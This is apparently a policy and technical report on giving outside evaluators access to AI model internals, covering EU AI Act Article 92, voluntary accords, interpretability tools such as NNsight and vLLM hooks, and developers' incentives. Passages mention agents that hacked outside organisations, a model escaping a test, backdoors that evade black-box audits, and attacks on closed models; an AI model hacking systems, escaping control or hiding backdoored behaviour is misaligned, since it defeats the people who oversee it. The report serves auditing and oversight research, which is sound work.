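FHIR divides a medical record into "resources", such as a patient, a prescription or an observation, and defines the fields of each. To get a patient's blood pressure, an app sends a web request for observations with the blood pressure code and gets back the values, units and dates.

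From 2009, the US government spent tens of billions of dollars helping hospitals and doctors buy electronic record systems, but the systems often couldn't exchange data. In 2015 federal rules began to require certified software to have an API through which patients' apps could fetch records. The rules didn't name a format, so suppliers could use their own designs, and an app developer might still have to write separate code for each one.

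Congress went further in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which required APIs that outsiders could use "without special effort" and prohibited "information blocking", meaning unreasonable interference with access to records. The health department's 2020 rule named FHIR Release 4 as the format, along with a guide to the minimum data and a convention for logging in. Suppliers had until the end of 2022 to comply.

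By then the industry had been using FHIR for years. Suppliers and hospitals had formed the Argonaut Project in 2014 to agree on practical details, and Apple used the project's work in 2018 to bring hospital records to the iPhone. Release 4, published at the end of 2018, was the first version in which HL7 promised to keep parts of the specification stable. FHIR took 11 years to go from first draft to compulsory use, and the regulators did very little of the engineering.

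Epic's opposition to the proposed rule supports the regulatory view particularly well. Epic, the largest supplier of hospital records software in the United States, belonged to the Argonaut Project and supported FHIR in its products. Yet in early 2020 its chief executive, Judy Faulkner, urged hospitals to oppose the rule, citing patients' privacy. Whatever the merits of the privacy argument, Epic had accepted the shared interface but still resisted losing control over who could use it.

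Most US hospitals now report that patients can connect apps through FHIR, although relatively few patients do. To be certified, suppliers must pass a government-backed set of conformance tests called Inferno. The tests check that a system answers correctly, but a hospital may still leave optional fields empty or record the same fact differently from other hospitals. App developers have also complained about fees and a lack of realistic test data.

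Neither case is fully comparable to AI. Bank customers and patients wanted their own data, which gave them a claim that a researcher studying someone else's model doesn't have. The data was also familiar, such as account balances, which mean the same thing at every bank, whereas two developers may build their models' layers quite differently.

### What Article 92 gives the European Commission

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal power to demand access to a closed model. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, may evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check whether a company is complying with the Act, if the company's documents haven't settled the matter, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and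 may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, requires each decision requesting access to specify the technical means, components, conditions and time limit. The decision may also set a minimum connection speed. Access can extend to a model's weights, the machines that host it and everything the developer's own employees can use. The European Commission may order a company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators are doing.

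Under one item on the list, the Commission may request access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The regulation doesn't define "system state", but the term seems to include activations. If so, the Commission could already demand to read and change them, which is roughly what an internals-access interface would provide.

The Commission would have to work out the form of each request for activations, because the regulation doesn't specify how a request should name a layer or in what format the numbers should be returned. The regulation does have precise rules for a company's written reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, which must be on A4 with margins of at least 2.5 centimetres and in at least 12-point type.

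Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use this power, so Article 92 gives no right of access to a university group that wants to study Claude or GPT-6. When the Commission chooses experts, it has to consider any contracts they have had with a provider in at least the previous 12 months, which could be awkward for evaluators who make their living from such contracts.

These powers have been usable since 2 August 2026, and a company that refuses access risks a fine. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, the 3 percent limit applies, because it exceeds €15 million once turnover is above €500 million. The rules for high-risk AI systems, however, don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts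 enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

So far, the publicly known enforcement consists of requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that escapes from a test.

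Staffing may limit evaluations more than legal authority does. The unit that would carry them out had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If each developer supplied different tools, a team of that size would spend much of its time learning them.

### What the Code of Practice promises outside evaluators

The Act's Code of Practice covers evaluators whom the Commission hasn't appointed. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies meet their legal obligations. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed.

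Signatories to the safety and security commitments in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators adequate free access to any model already on the market. This access covers the model's most capable version, that version's written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety measures. It doesn't include activations or gradients, and it corresponds to the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' three access levels.

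The signatory also chooses how to provide access. It may offer an API, invite evaluators to its premises, supply them with hardware or publish the weights. These options differ so much that two companies could both keep the promise and evaluators still might not be able to reuse any code written for one with the other.

Signatories must also have outside evaluators test models as part of their risk assessments. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Where the duty applies, evaluators are entitled only to "appropriate" access, which the Code does not define.

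AEF-1, a separate standard for evaluators, has much the same gap. Charnock and colleagues report that it requires "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever is under evaluation, but doesn't list which kinds of access are sufficient in each case. In their example of current practice, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which shows why evaluators want firmer terms.

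### The White House Accord and Amodei's proposals

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 92. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has now agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance by then, but the auditors have no deadline for completing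 any of their work.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls are meant, among other things, to make sure that models don't get into computer systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor could check this by reading logs and interviewing staff, without looking at the model's activations. The "minimum standards" apply to each company's own controls, so they don't cover an interface for outsiders.

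Avani Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The question is fair, though she has a commercial interest in the answer because Schellman sells accredited AI assessments. The accord might become stricter. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the signing that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

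Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants Congress to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for a law on frontier developers, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block dangerous training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it.

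Embedded evaluators could inspect the model's internals with the developer's own tools, so such a law might greatly widen permission to inspect without producing a shared interface. The law's prospects are also doubtful. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

California, New York and Illinois already have laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements the law to influence other governments.

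| Text | Status in December 2026 | Access for outsiders | Technical interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92, and its implementing regulation | In force, with fines | The Commission and its appointed experts, on request; may include weights and system state | None in common; each decision specifies the means |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the Act | Independent evaluators, with exemptions | None; the company chooses the means |
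| White House Accord | Voluntary, with dates from 31 December | An external auditor whom the company hires | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force | None required; the company discloses its use of evaluators | None |
| Amodei's proposals | Principles for a possible law | Outside testers and embedded evaluators | Left open |

Only Article 92 requires a company to give model access to someone it didn't choose, and the article leaves the interface to be decided case by case.

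### Inspect and the influence of a public user

Governments can also spread a convention by using it themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released its evaluation software, Inspect, in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. The institute has no legal power to require a company to submit a model or anyone to adopt its software.

An Inspect test has three main parts. A dataset holds the questions and expected answers, a "solver" determines how the model works on each question (for example, whether it may run programs in a sealed-off computer), and a "scorer" marks the result. An evaluator who has written a test of 200 hacking puzzles can run it on another company's model by changing the model's name, because Inspect's adapters translate the requests for the new supplier. Inspect records every run in the same log format, so a second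 team can check what happened.

Other evaluators had good reason to adopt Inspect, which was free, saved them from maintaining their own software, and came with a growing library of ready-made tests. The institute was also a substantial user, having assessed 30 models in two years by Hurel and colleagues' count. Apollo Research adopted Inspect, and METR, another evaluator, began moving to it from its own system. Walmart had a similar effect on the spread of radio-frequency tags, though unlike the institute, it could refuse to buy from suppliers who ignored its choice.

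Inspect spread among testers and works through whatever access a developer already sells or grants, so no developer had to expose anything new for it to succeed. A public body could probably spread a format for requests about activations in the same way, by writing tools for open-weight models and using them in its own work. But it couldn't persuade a closed developer to accept those requests just by publishing the software.

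### Immature designs and private compliance

Legislation could fix a design before anyone knows what a good one looks like. In open banking, for example, European rules that Britain had adopted made customers log in to their bank again every 90 days to keep each app connected. Many didn't, and their apps stopped working. The rule took effect in 2019, and the Financial Conduct Authority didn't drop it until 2022.

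The American health rule also tied suppliers to one version of FHIR, Release 4. HL7 published Release 5 in March 2023, three months after the rule's deadline for Release 4. The health department had foreseen this problem and created a procedure that lets suppliers move to newer versions it has approved, but the legal minimum remained Release 4.

Methods for studying model internals change faster than either banking or medical records. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more readable features, probably one of the most promising techniques. That same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was giving them lower priority after disappointing results. A law that required an interface built around sparse autoencoders would have been outdated almost at once. It would be safer to require basic operations, such as reading or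 replacing an activation, because many techniques depend on them.

Companies can also comply through private arrangements. A developer might bring in a few evaluators under confidentiality agreements, give them a company laptop and the in-house tools, and satisfy every current text except perhaps a demanding request under Article 92. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with evaluators already work without a shared interface. Such arrangements may be adequate for the safety of a particular model, and may even allow a deeper look than an API would, but they give no access to researchers who aren't invited.

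Defenders of regulation can reply that a law may require access and leave the form to engineers. The EU did this in banking with its second Payment Services Directive, which obliged banks to let authorised firms reach customers' accounts but did not prescribe one API. Several industry groups wrote specifications, including the Berlin Group's, France's STET and Poland's PolishAPI, and banks interpreted them differently. Companies such as Tink then built businesses on adapters that connect an app to thousands of banks. Firms did gain access, but they permanently need this layer of translation. The Commission's 2023 reform proposals tightened the requirements on banks' interfaces but did not mandate a single format.

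The American rules of 2015 had a similar result, and regulators fixed it five years later by naming FHIR. They could do so because FHIR had been tested and the main suppliers already used it. Britain managed with less preparation, but it had nine banks, a common deadline and a well-funded body with someone in charge. A legislature acting now on model internals would have to follow Britain's approach, with a harder technical problem and companies that are mostly outside its territory. Requiring access first looks more practical, as long as someone is working on the form of that access in the meantime.

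The EU may be able to do some of that work without new legislation. Every Article 92 decision has to specify the technical means, so the Commission could specify the same operations in the same format each time. No official has announced such a plan, but a unit with only 36 staff would have good reason to want one. After two or three decisions, a developer expecting to receive one would have a fairly clear idea of what to build.

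## Whether an interface to model internals is ready to be copied

A regulator that wanted every developer to support the same operations would need a design to start from, and so would a developer that wanted to publish an interface first. Chat completions, ONNX and MCP were working software before other companies adopted them. Tools for reading and changing activations also exist, but they run on models whose weights the researcher or a host already has. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described outside access to the internals of frontier systems as highly limited, and since then none of these tools has given outside researchers access to the internals of a closed frontier model.

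### NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

The most complete candidate pairs the Python library NNsight with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs NNsight experiments on models too large for most universities to run. Northeastern University develops both with money from the US National Science Foundation.

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that academics mostly study weak models. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 percent used models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 percent. Part of the reason is that large models are hard to run. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory, which means many chips spread over several machines.

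Researchers usually insert their code into the program that runs the model, so they need their own copy of the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues separate the code from that program by turning it into an "intervention graph", a description of the experiment that can be sent to whichever computer holds the weights.

The model's own computation is also a graph, made of values and operations, much like an ONNX file. The experiment adds a second, smaller graph, and two kinds of edges join them. A getter carries a value from the model into the experiment, and a setter carries a value from the experiment back into the model. If *V* and *A* are the model's values and operations, and *V*′ and *A*′ are the experiment's, then

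getters ⊆ *V* × *A*′  and  setters ⊆ *V*′ × *A*

The combined graph can't contain a loop. An experiment can use what it reads at layer 5 to change layer 9, but not the reverse within the same forward pass, because layer 9 depends on layer 5.

In the paper's example, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and set three numbers inside layer 16 to 10. The model's next word was "lie".

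### Adding a vector to one layer

Steering is a common experiment of this kind. The researcher adds a vector (a list of numbers) to a layer's activations and checks how the output changes. To get the vector, the researcher can run the model on prompts with and without some property, such as an instruction to be brief, and subtract one set's average activations from the other's.

With NNsight's November 2026 release, the experiment looks like this:

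```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel
import torch

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)
v = torch.load("direction.pt")   # 768 numbers

with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    h = model.transformer.h[6].output.clone().save()
    model.transformer.h[6].output[:] = h + v
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

This version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers for each token. The prompt has ten tokens, so `h` holds 7,680 numbers. The first line inside the `with` block copies the seventh layer's output (layers are numbered from zero), and the second adds `v` to every token's numbers. GPT-2 then runs its last five layers on the changed values, and the third line saves the output scores. Deleting the second line gives the unchanged output for comparison.

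A toy model with two numbers per token shows the effect. Suppose the last token's activation is (1.0, 0.2), and the model scores "Paris" at twice the first number and "Rome" at twice the second. The scores are 2.0 and 0.4, which the standard formula, softmax, turns into an 83 percent chance of "Paris". Adding the vector (−0.5, 1.0) to the activation changes it to (0.5, 1.2). The scores become 1.0 and 2.4, and the chance of "Paris" falls to 20 percent.

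To run the experiment on a bigger model, the researcher changes the model's name and adds `remote=True`. NDIF then runs the code on its own machines during the model's forward pass and returns only the values marked with `save`. But for a Llama model, the researcher also has to replace `model.transformer.h` with `model.model.layers`, because the programmers of the two models named the same part differently.

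### A server that many researchers share

NDIF keeps one copy of each model loaded and lets many people use it at once. It blocks direct access to the weights and permits only approved operations, so that one person's experiment can't interfere with another's. At least one closed developer has already built a tool that let its own staff inspect large models remotely. Anthropic's Garçon, built some years ago, allowed researchers to run any code they liked, so each user needed a separate copy of the model.

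Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed their system, NNsight, against three rival libraries on patching activations between runs. With Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine, NNsight took 0.335 seconds for 32 examples and the others took between 0.332 and 0.352 seconds, so speed gives little reason to prefer one over another.

The developers tested remote runs on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The network added a roughly constant delay, and NDIF was faster than the researchers' own computing node for models with 3 billion parameters or more. With NDIF, researchers also didn't have to wait for the weights to load. Petals, a system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, matched NDIF on ordinary text generation but was much slower at patching, because it had to send the activations to the researcher and back. These are the developers' own tests of one kind of experiment, but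 the Petals result is a good reason to run the researcher's code next to the weights.

According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free to researchers and students with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. It runs at the University of Illinois. In June 2026, NDIF's home page listed the hardware as one machine with eight H200 chips and six machines with four older A40s each. The models on offer included Llama 3.1, with up to 405 billion parameters, and DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion, both released by early 2025. The home page credits NDIF and NNsight with more than 110 papers, while another NDIF page lists 32. By either count, this is a working research tool, though a small one compared with MCP.

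### The claim to be a standard

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say they are defining a "technical standard" for the kind of access that Bucknall and Trager called for. David Bau, who directs NDIF, went further in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024), describing NDIF as a pilot for standards that companies or regulators could use later. Closed developers could limit how much data leaves the server, so that copying the weights would take months and be easy to notice.

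In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) asked the US government to set up a working group on such standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Bau's co-authors came from Goodfire, Transluce and MIT. A shared interface to internals therefore has named supporters, although most of them build or use tools that would benefit from it.

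NNsight and NDIF still look more like an implementation than a specification. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that their system gives no access to models such as GPT-4 or Claude, and they encourage commercial providers to adopt it. A provider that did so would be copying a design that is still changing. By April 2026, NNsight's guide described a different mechanism from the paper's. The library now extracts the researcher's code and runs it in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs a value that the model hasn't computed yet. This lets researchers write ordinary Python, but a developer may find that harder to check for safety than a graph of approved operations.

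Small details have changed too. In the April guide's examples, a GPT-2 layer returned a bundle of items, and the researcher had to write `output[0]` to get the activations. In the November release, the layer returns the activations directly. The old line still runs, but `output[0]` now selects the first prompt in the batch, so an experiment on several prompts would change only the first, without warning.

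### TransformerLens and the problem of names

TransformerLens, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda originally developed, rewrites each model in its own code so that the same part has the same name in every model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes it as a response to standard software that suits training models better than examining their internals. But someone has to rewrite every new design by hand, and the copy may not behave exactly like the original. For a closed model, only its developer could do the rewriting.

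*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) offers an adapter instead. The library runs on top of NNsight and gives common names to the parts of more than 50 models, so `model.layers_output[5]` works for GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. When a model loads, the library runs checks, including whether the arrays have the expected shape and whether changing an activation changes the output.

When Hugging Face updated its widely used model library, Llama and Qwen layers began to return their activations in a different form, and many interpretability experiments went wrong without an error message. Dumas reports that nnterp's checks caught the change on the first day. The checks work like a small conformance test, though Dumas calls them sanity checks and warns that they may miss subtle faults.

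### Activation hooks in inference servers

Companies and evaluators mostly run open-weight models on inference servers such as vLLM, which are much faster than research libraries. They are faster partly because they remove the points where a researcher could intervene in the model's computation. A "hook" restores one of these points by running extra code each time a chosen layer finishes.

vLLM added its own way to read activations in version 0.18, mainly for a commercial reason. In "speculative decoding", a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, which can make replies two to five times faster. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that the best draft models need the large model's activations, so their developers need a great many activations for training. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* also mentions analysis of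 internals as a use. The feature covers only the tokens in the prompt, it can't change anything, and the server's operator has to turn it on. Still, it shows that the market can produce access to activations when they make a model cheaper to run.

Other groups have written add-ons that do more. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's add-on, which can read attention (the part of a layer that moves information between tokens) and can both read and change activations. In *vLLM.hook*, Ko and Chen (2026) report that a steering experiment took about 2.7 seconds with the add-on and 25 with Hugging Face's library. Project DMX's *Beyond Hidden States* promotes another add-on, which covers more kinds of internal value than vLLM's own feature. NNsight also has a version for vLLM.

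*vLLM-Lens* works with the evaluation tool Inspect and comes from the same British government software account. It does little besides read or add to the activations between layers, but it can run open-weight models with a trillion parameters. In its developers' test, it was 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. The developers had tuned vLLM-Lens on the computers they used for the test. They also found that a newer version of NNsight was equally fast on one chip, but 1.9 times slower on four.

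vLLM therefore has at least five interfaces for reading activations, and some researchers still write their own. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes a vLLM hook that works only with one of the server's speed optimisations switched off and an "insecure serialization" setting switched on. The hook also has to handle two-dimensional arrays, where Hugging Face's are three-dimensional. *VERS* (2026) reports that vLLM stores what researchers think of as one activation in two pieces, so its hook has to edit their sum. Reading only one piece would give plausible but wrong numbers.

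### Ember and Silico

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has sold access to model internals as a product. In December 2024 it launched Ember, a hosted API for two of Meta's Llama models. Users searched a list of features that a sparse autoencoder had found and turned them up or down, rather than handling raw activations. This was easier for application developers, but it tied the interface to a method that soon lost favour at Google DeepMind.

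Silico, a newer product, is for companies that train or fine-tune models. Goodfire describes it as a workspace where an AI agent plans and runs experiments on the customer's model, finds faults and helps correct them. Customers must request access. Silico could make developers more used to inspecting their own models, but it doesn't let an outsider inspect someone else's. Goodfire also has an agreement with OpenAI, but a contract between two companies doesn't give other researchers an interface to copy.

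### An interface designed for closed models

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface for closed developers. The interface would give evaluators "analytical signals" from inside the model but not its weights. The model would run on confidential-computing hardware, which keeps data encrypted in memory and can prove which software is running. A separate system would control what leaves the machine. According to the paper, the hardware is ready for production, but developers still have to build and test the interface.

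Some evidence now supports the claim about hardware. In November 2026, *Double Blind Evals* reported what it called the first evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model under this kind of protection. The developer didn't hand over its weights, and the evaluators didn't reveal their test questions. As next steps, the paper proposes spreading the system over many machines and adding "deferred execution frameworks" that hide the model's architecture. NNsight is software of this kind, so the two lines of work could plausibly be combined.

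Evaluators already want deeper access, so demand is not the obstacle. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without it, outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify developers' claims about loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in place.

| Candidate | What a researcher can do | Who runs it | Models within reach |
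|---|---|---|---|
| NNsight and NDIF | Read and change activations anywhere in the model; compute gradients | The researcher, or NDIF's shared service | Open-weight |
| TransformerLens | Read and change activations in rewritten copies of models | The researcher | Open-weight |
| vLLM's own feature | Read activations for prompt tokens | The server's operator | Any model the operator has, in practice open-weight |
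| vLLM Hook | Read attention and activations; add vectors | The server's operator | As above |
| vLLM-Lens | Read activations between layers; add vectors | The server's operator | As above, up to a trillion parameters |
| Ember | Find features and turn them up or down | Goodfire | Two Llama models |
| Silico | Diagnose and correct a model | Goodfire and its customers | The customer's own |
| Evaluation Instrumentation Interface | Receive signals from inside the model | Nobody yet | None yet |

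### The case for a small common core

It would be easier to agree on a few operations than on everything NNsight can do. Researchers raised this possibility while discussing Tinker, an API that Thinking Machines released in October 2025. Earlier fine-tuning services took a customer's data and trained the model with the supplier's own algorithm. Tinker instead offers basic steps that customers can combine into their own algorithms. But the weights stay on the company's machines, and customers can't run arbitrary code there.

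The participants disagreed about whether the same approach would work for internals. One expected that hooks for activations would make such an API much more complicated and might serve only a small part of the research. Another thought most interpretability work on frontier models would only need to save the "residual stream" and add to it, perhaps at a single layer.

The residual stream is a running total. In nearly all current language models, each layer adds its result to a list of numbers for each token and passes the total on. If *h* is that list after some layer, the core consists of returning *h* and replacing it with

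*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *v* is the researcher's vector and *α* sets its strength. An invented request for the second operation shows how little it would have to contain:

```json
{"prompt": "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of",
 "depth": 0.5, "tokens": "all",
 "operation": "add", "vector": "v1", "scale": 2}
```

The participants were guessing from experience, but IBM's add-on provides a rough check. Of the eight uses that Ko and colleagues list for vLLM Hook, five only need to read or add to activations between layers. These include two that detect made-up answers and one that judges whether an agent's next action follows an attacker's instructions. The other three need access to attention, which the core leaves out. The core also leaves out gradients, so it would fall well short of Charnock and colleagues' AL3.

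Even these two operations need careful definitions. The specification would have to state whether layer numbering starts at zero, whether the values are taken before or after normalisation (a rescaling step), and whether the request covers the model's reply or just the prompt. vLLM's documentation warns users that the last layer's activations are returned unnormalised.

Reading also produces a lot of data. A million activations of 10,000 numbers each, at two bytes per number, take up 20 gigabytes, and researchers often train sparse autoencoders on 500 million or more, or at least 10 terabytes. A developer is unlikely to let that much data leave its servers. It could train a simple probe on its own machines and return only about 10,000 numbers, but it would then have to offer probe training as a third operation. Each analysis that moves to the server makes the core bigger. Letting researchers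 submit their own code would avoid adding operations one by one, but it would give attackers more to exploit.

### Whether models and methods vary too much

The evidence suggests that differences in model design, a possible objection to an early standard, are manageable for the residual stream. vLLM-Lens ran the same task, with three lie-detection probes and 371 examples, on Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT OSS, DeepSeek V3.2, Zhipu's GLM 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The models ranged from 27 billion to a trillion parameters, and each run took less than six minutes. So a common tool already covers open-weight models from five developers, two of which also have closed frontier models. However, vLLM's engineers had already adapted each model to the server, and outsiders don't know how far the designs of GPT-6 or Claude differ from the usual one.

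The objection is stronger for anything more detailed. IBM's example file for detecting malicious prompts lists 41 attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention, by layer and number. The list applies to one 8-billion-parameter Granite model and would be meaningless for another model. Steering vectors don't transfer either. A steering vector is a list of numbers whose length can differ between models, and even when the lengths match, the numbers may not mean the same thing. An interface can still let a researcher use the same code to find the right vector in each model.

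Methods also change quickly. One participant in the Tinker discussion said that the field had largely moved from copying attention patterns between prompts to working with the residual stream. A core designed a few years earlier might have standardised the wrong part of the model, and one designed now could become outdated too. The core would also have gaps, as ONNX's list of operators did.

But newer methods often use the same simple operations. *VERS*, from November 2026, steers a model by editing a written explanation of its activations. Although this approach would have been hard to anticipate when Tinker came out, it still acts on the model through a hook that adds a stored vector to the residual stream.

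### One experiment on two closed models

Running one experiment unchanged on two developers' closed models would settle much of this disagreement. A lie-detection probe would be a good choice, because results from open-weight models already exist for comparison. The researcher would write one script to collect activations halfway through the model, train the probe, test it on new examples, and then add a vector to the activations to see whether the model's honesty changes. To switch developers, the researcher would change only the server address, the key and the model name, as customers do when they move from OpenAI to Google with chat completions.

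A few checks would show whether both servers had carried out the script's instructions correctly. Adding a vector of zeros should leave the output unchanged. Reading a layer straight after adding *v* should return *h* + *v*, apart from rounding. Each developer could also repeat the run with its in-house tools and check that the probe scored the same.

If the script worked on both models, the objection that model designs differ too much would be much weaker, at least for these two operations. If it had to be rewritten for the second model, the changes would show what the specification had left out. If a developer refused to take part, the obstacle would be permission, and the test would provide no evidence about the interface.

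## Whether a developer gains or loses by opening its models' internals

A developer might turn down such an experiment because it doesn't want to be the only one with its model open. The companies would then have a coordination problem, which a shared standard could help solve. But a developer might instead expect to lose by opening its model even if all its rivals did the same, in which case a standard wouldn't change its mind.

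### Four developers and two costs

Suppose there are four developers, and opening a model's internals costs each of them 5. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Outside research brings a developer that opens 3 in useful findings. It brings 1 more for each other developer that opens, because researchers build better tools when they can use them on several models. A developer that stays closed gets 0. If *k* other developers open and the cost is *c*, opening is worth

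3 + *k* − *c*

| Other developers that open | Value of opening at a cost of 5 | Value of opening at a cost of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −4 |
| 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 |

If opening costs 5, a developer that opens alone loses 2, but each developer gains 1 if all four open. The situation is stable whether all four are closed or all four are open, because no developer gains by switching alone. A consortium or a common deadline could move the group from closed to open.

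At a cost of 7, each developer loses 1 even when all four open, so they have no reason to agree to open. A legal penalty for staying closed would change that. If all four were already open, a penalty just above 1 would keep them from closing again. But a developer that expects to be the only one to open expects to lose 4, so the penalty has to be above 4 to make opening the better choice whatever the others do.

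A standard can still help at the higher cost of 7 if it lowers the cost of opening. When all four developers open, each breaks even at a cost of 6, so at 7 each loses. If a ready-made interface cut the cost to 5.5, each would gain when all four opened, and the remaining problem would be coordination.

The example assumes that a closed developer learns nothing from research on its rivals' models, which is doubtful because researchers publish their findings. Suppose the cost is 5 and a closed developer also gains 1 for each rival that opens. If the other three open, it earns 3 by staying closed and 1 by joining them. Every developer then prefers to stay closed whatever the others do, although all four would be better off if they all opened than if they all stayed closed. Getting them all to open would take a binding agreement or a law, not just a published specification.

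In each of these versions, four closed developers stay closed. The fact that no closed developer has opened its internals to outside researchers is therefore consistent with all of them. Which version is closest to the truth depends on what developers would actually gain and lose by opening their internals.

### What outsiders might find

The findings in the example are useful only if the developer would otherwise have missed them, since its own staff can already look inside the model.

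*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues in detail that auditors miss a lot when they can only query a model. They can show that a fault exists by finding a prompt that triggers it, but they cannot show that a fault is absent, because there are far too many possible prompts to test. Ordinary tests are particularly bad at finding backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem.

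One of their examples is a model that may pander to its users' politics. With queries, an auditor can only compare the model's replies to self-described liberals and conservatives. With access to activations, the auditor can also train a probe to predict a user's politics from them. If the probe fails, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to the user's politics, though a better probe might succeed.

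Access to internals can also help a developer fix its model. If an auditor traces a fault to particular parts of the model, the developer can try to correct those parts. Otherwise it mostly has to train the model on examples of the bad behaviour, which may leave the cause in place.

Outsiders have already found faults in closed models by studying the internals of other models. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using an open-source model's gradients to design an attack, then trying it on the closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic could learn from those attacks without opening their own models, which is an example of the free-riding problem. Attackers could learn from the same attacks, so staying closed only partly protected the companies.

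There appears to be no public case of an outsider finding a fault in a closed frontier model by examining its own internals. This is weak evidence against the benefits of opening internals, since outsiders have hardly ever had access to them.

The best measurements come from open-weight models. Goyal and colleagues scored their lie-detection probes by how often a probe rated a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On average, a probe without access to any of the model's hidden layers scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 conversations. A probe with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92 after only 100 conversations and 0.98 after 3,000. A developer could therefore offer auditors more data instead of access, but on average the extra data wouldn't fully close the gap.

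These gains varied between models. Full access added 0.21 to the score for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to spot from the text. Two developers could disagree in good faith about what outsiders would gain from access to their models' internals. The scores also fell sharply on kinds of lie that the probes hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average was 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on the others. An outside team might add most by thinking of kinds of lie that the developer hadn't tested.

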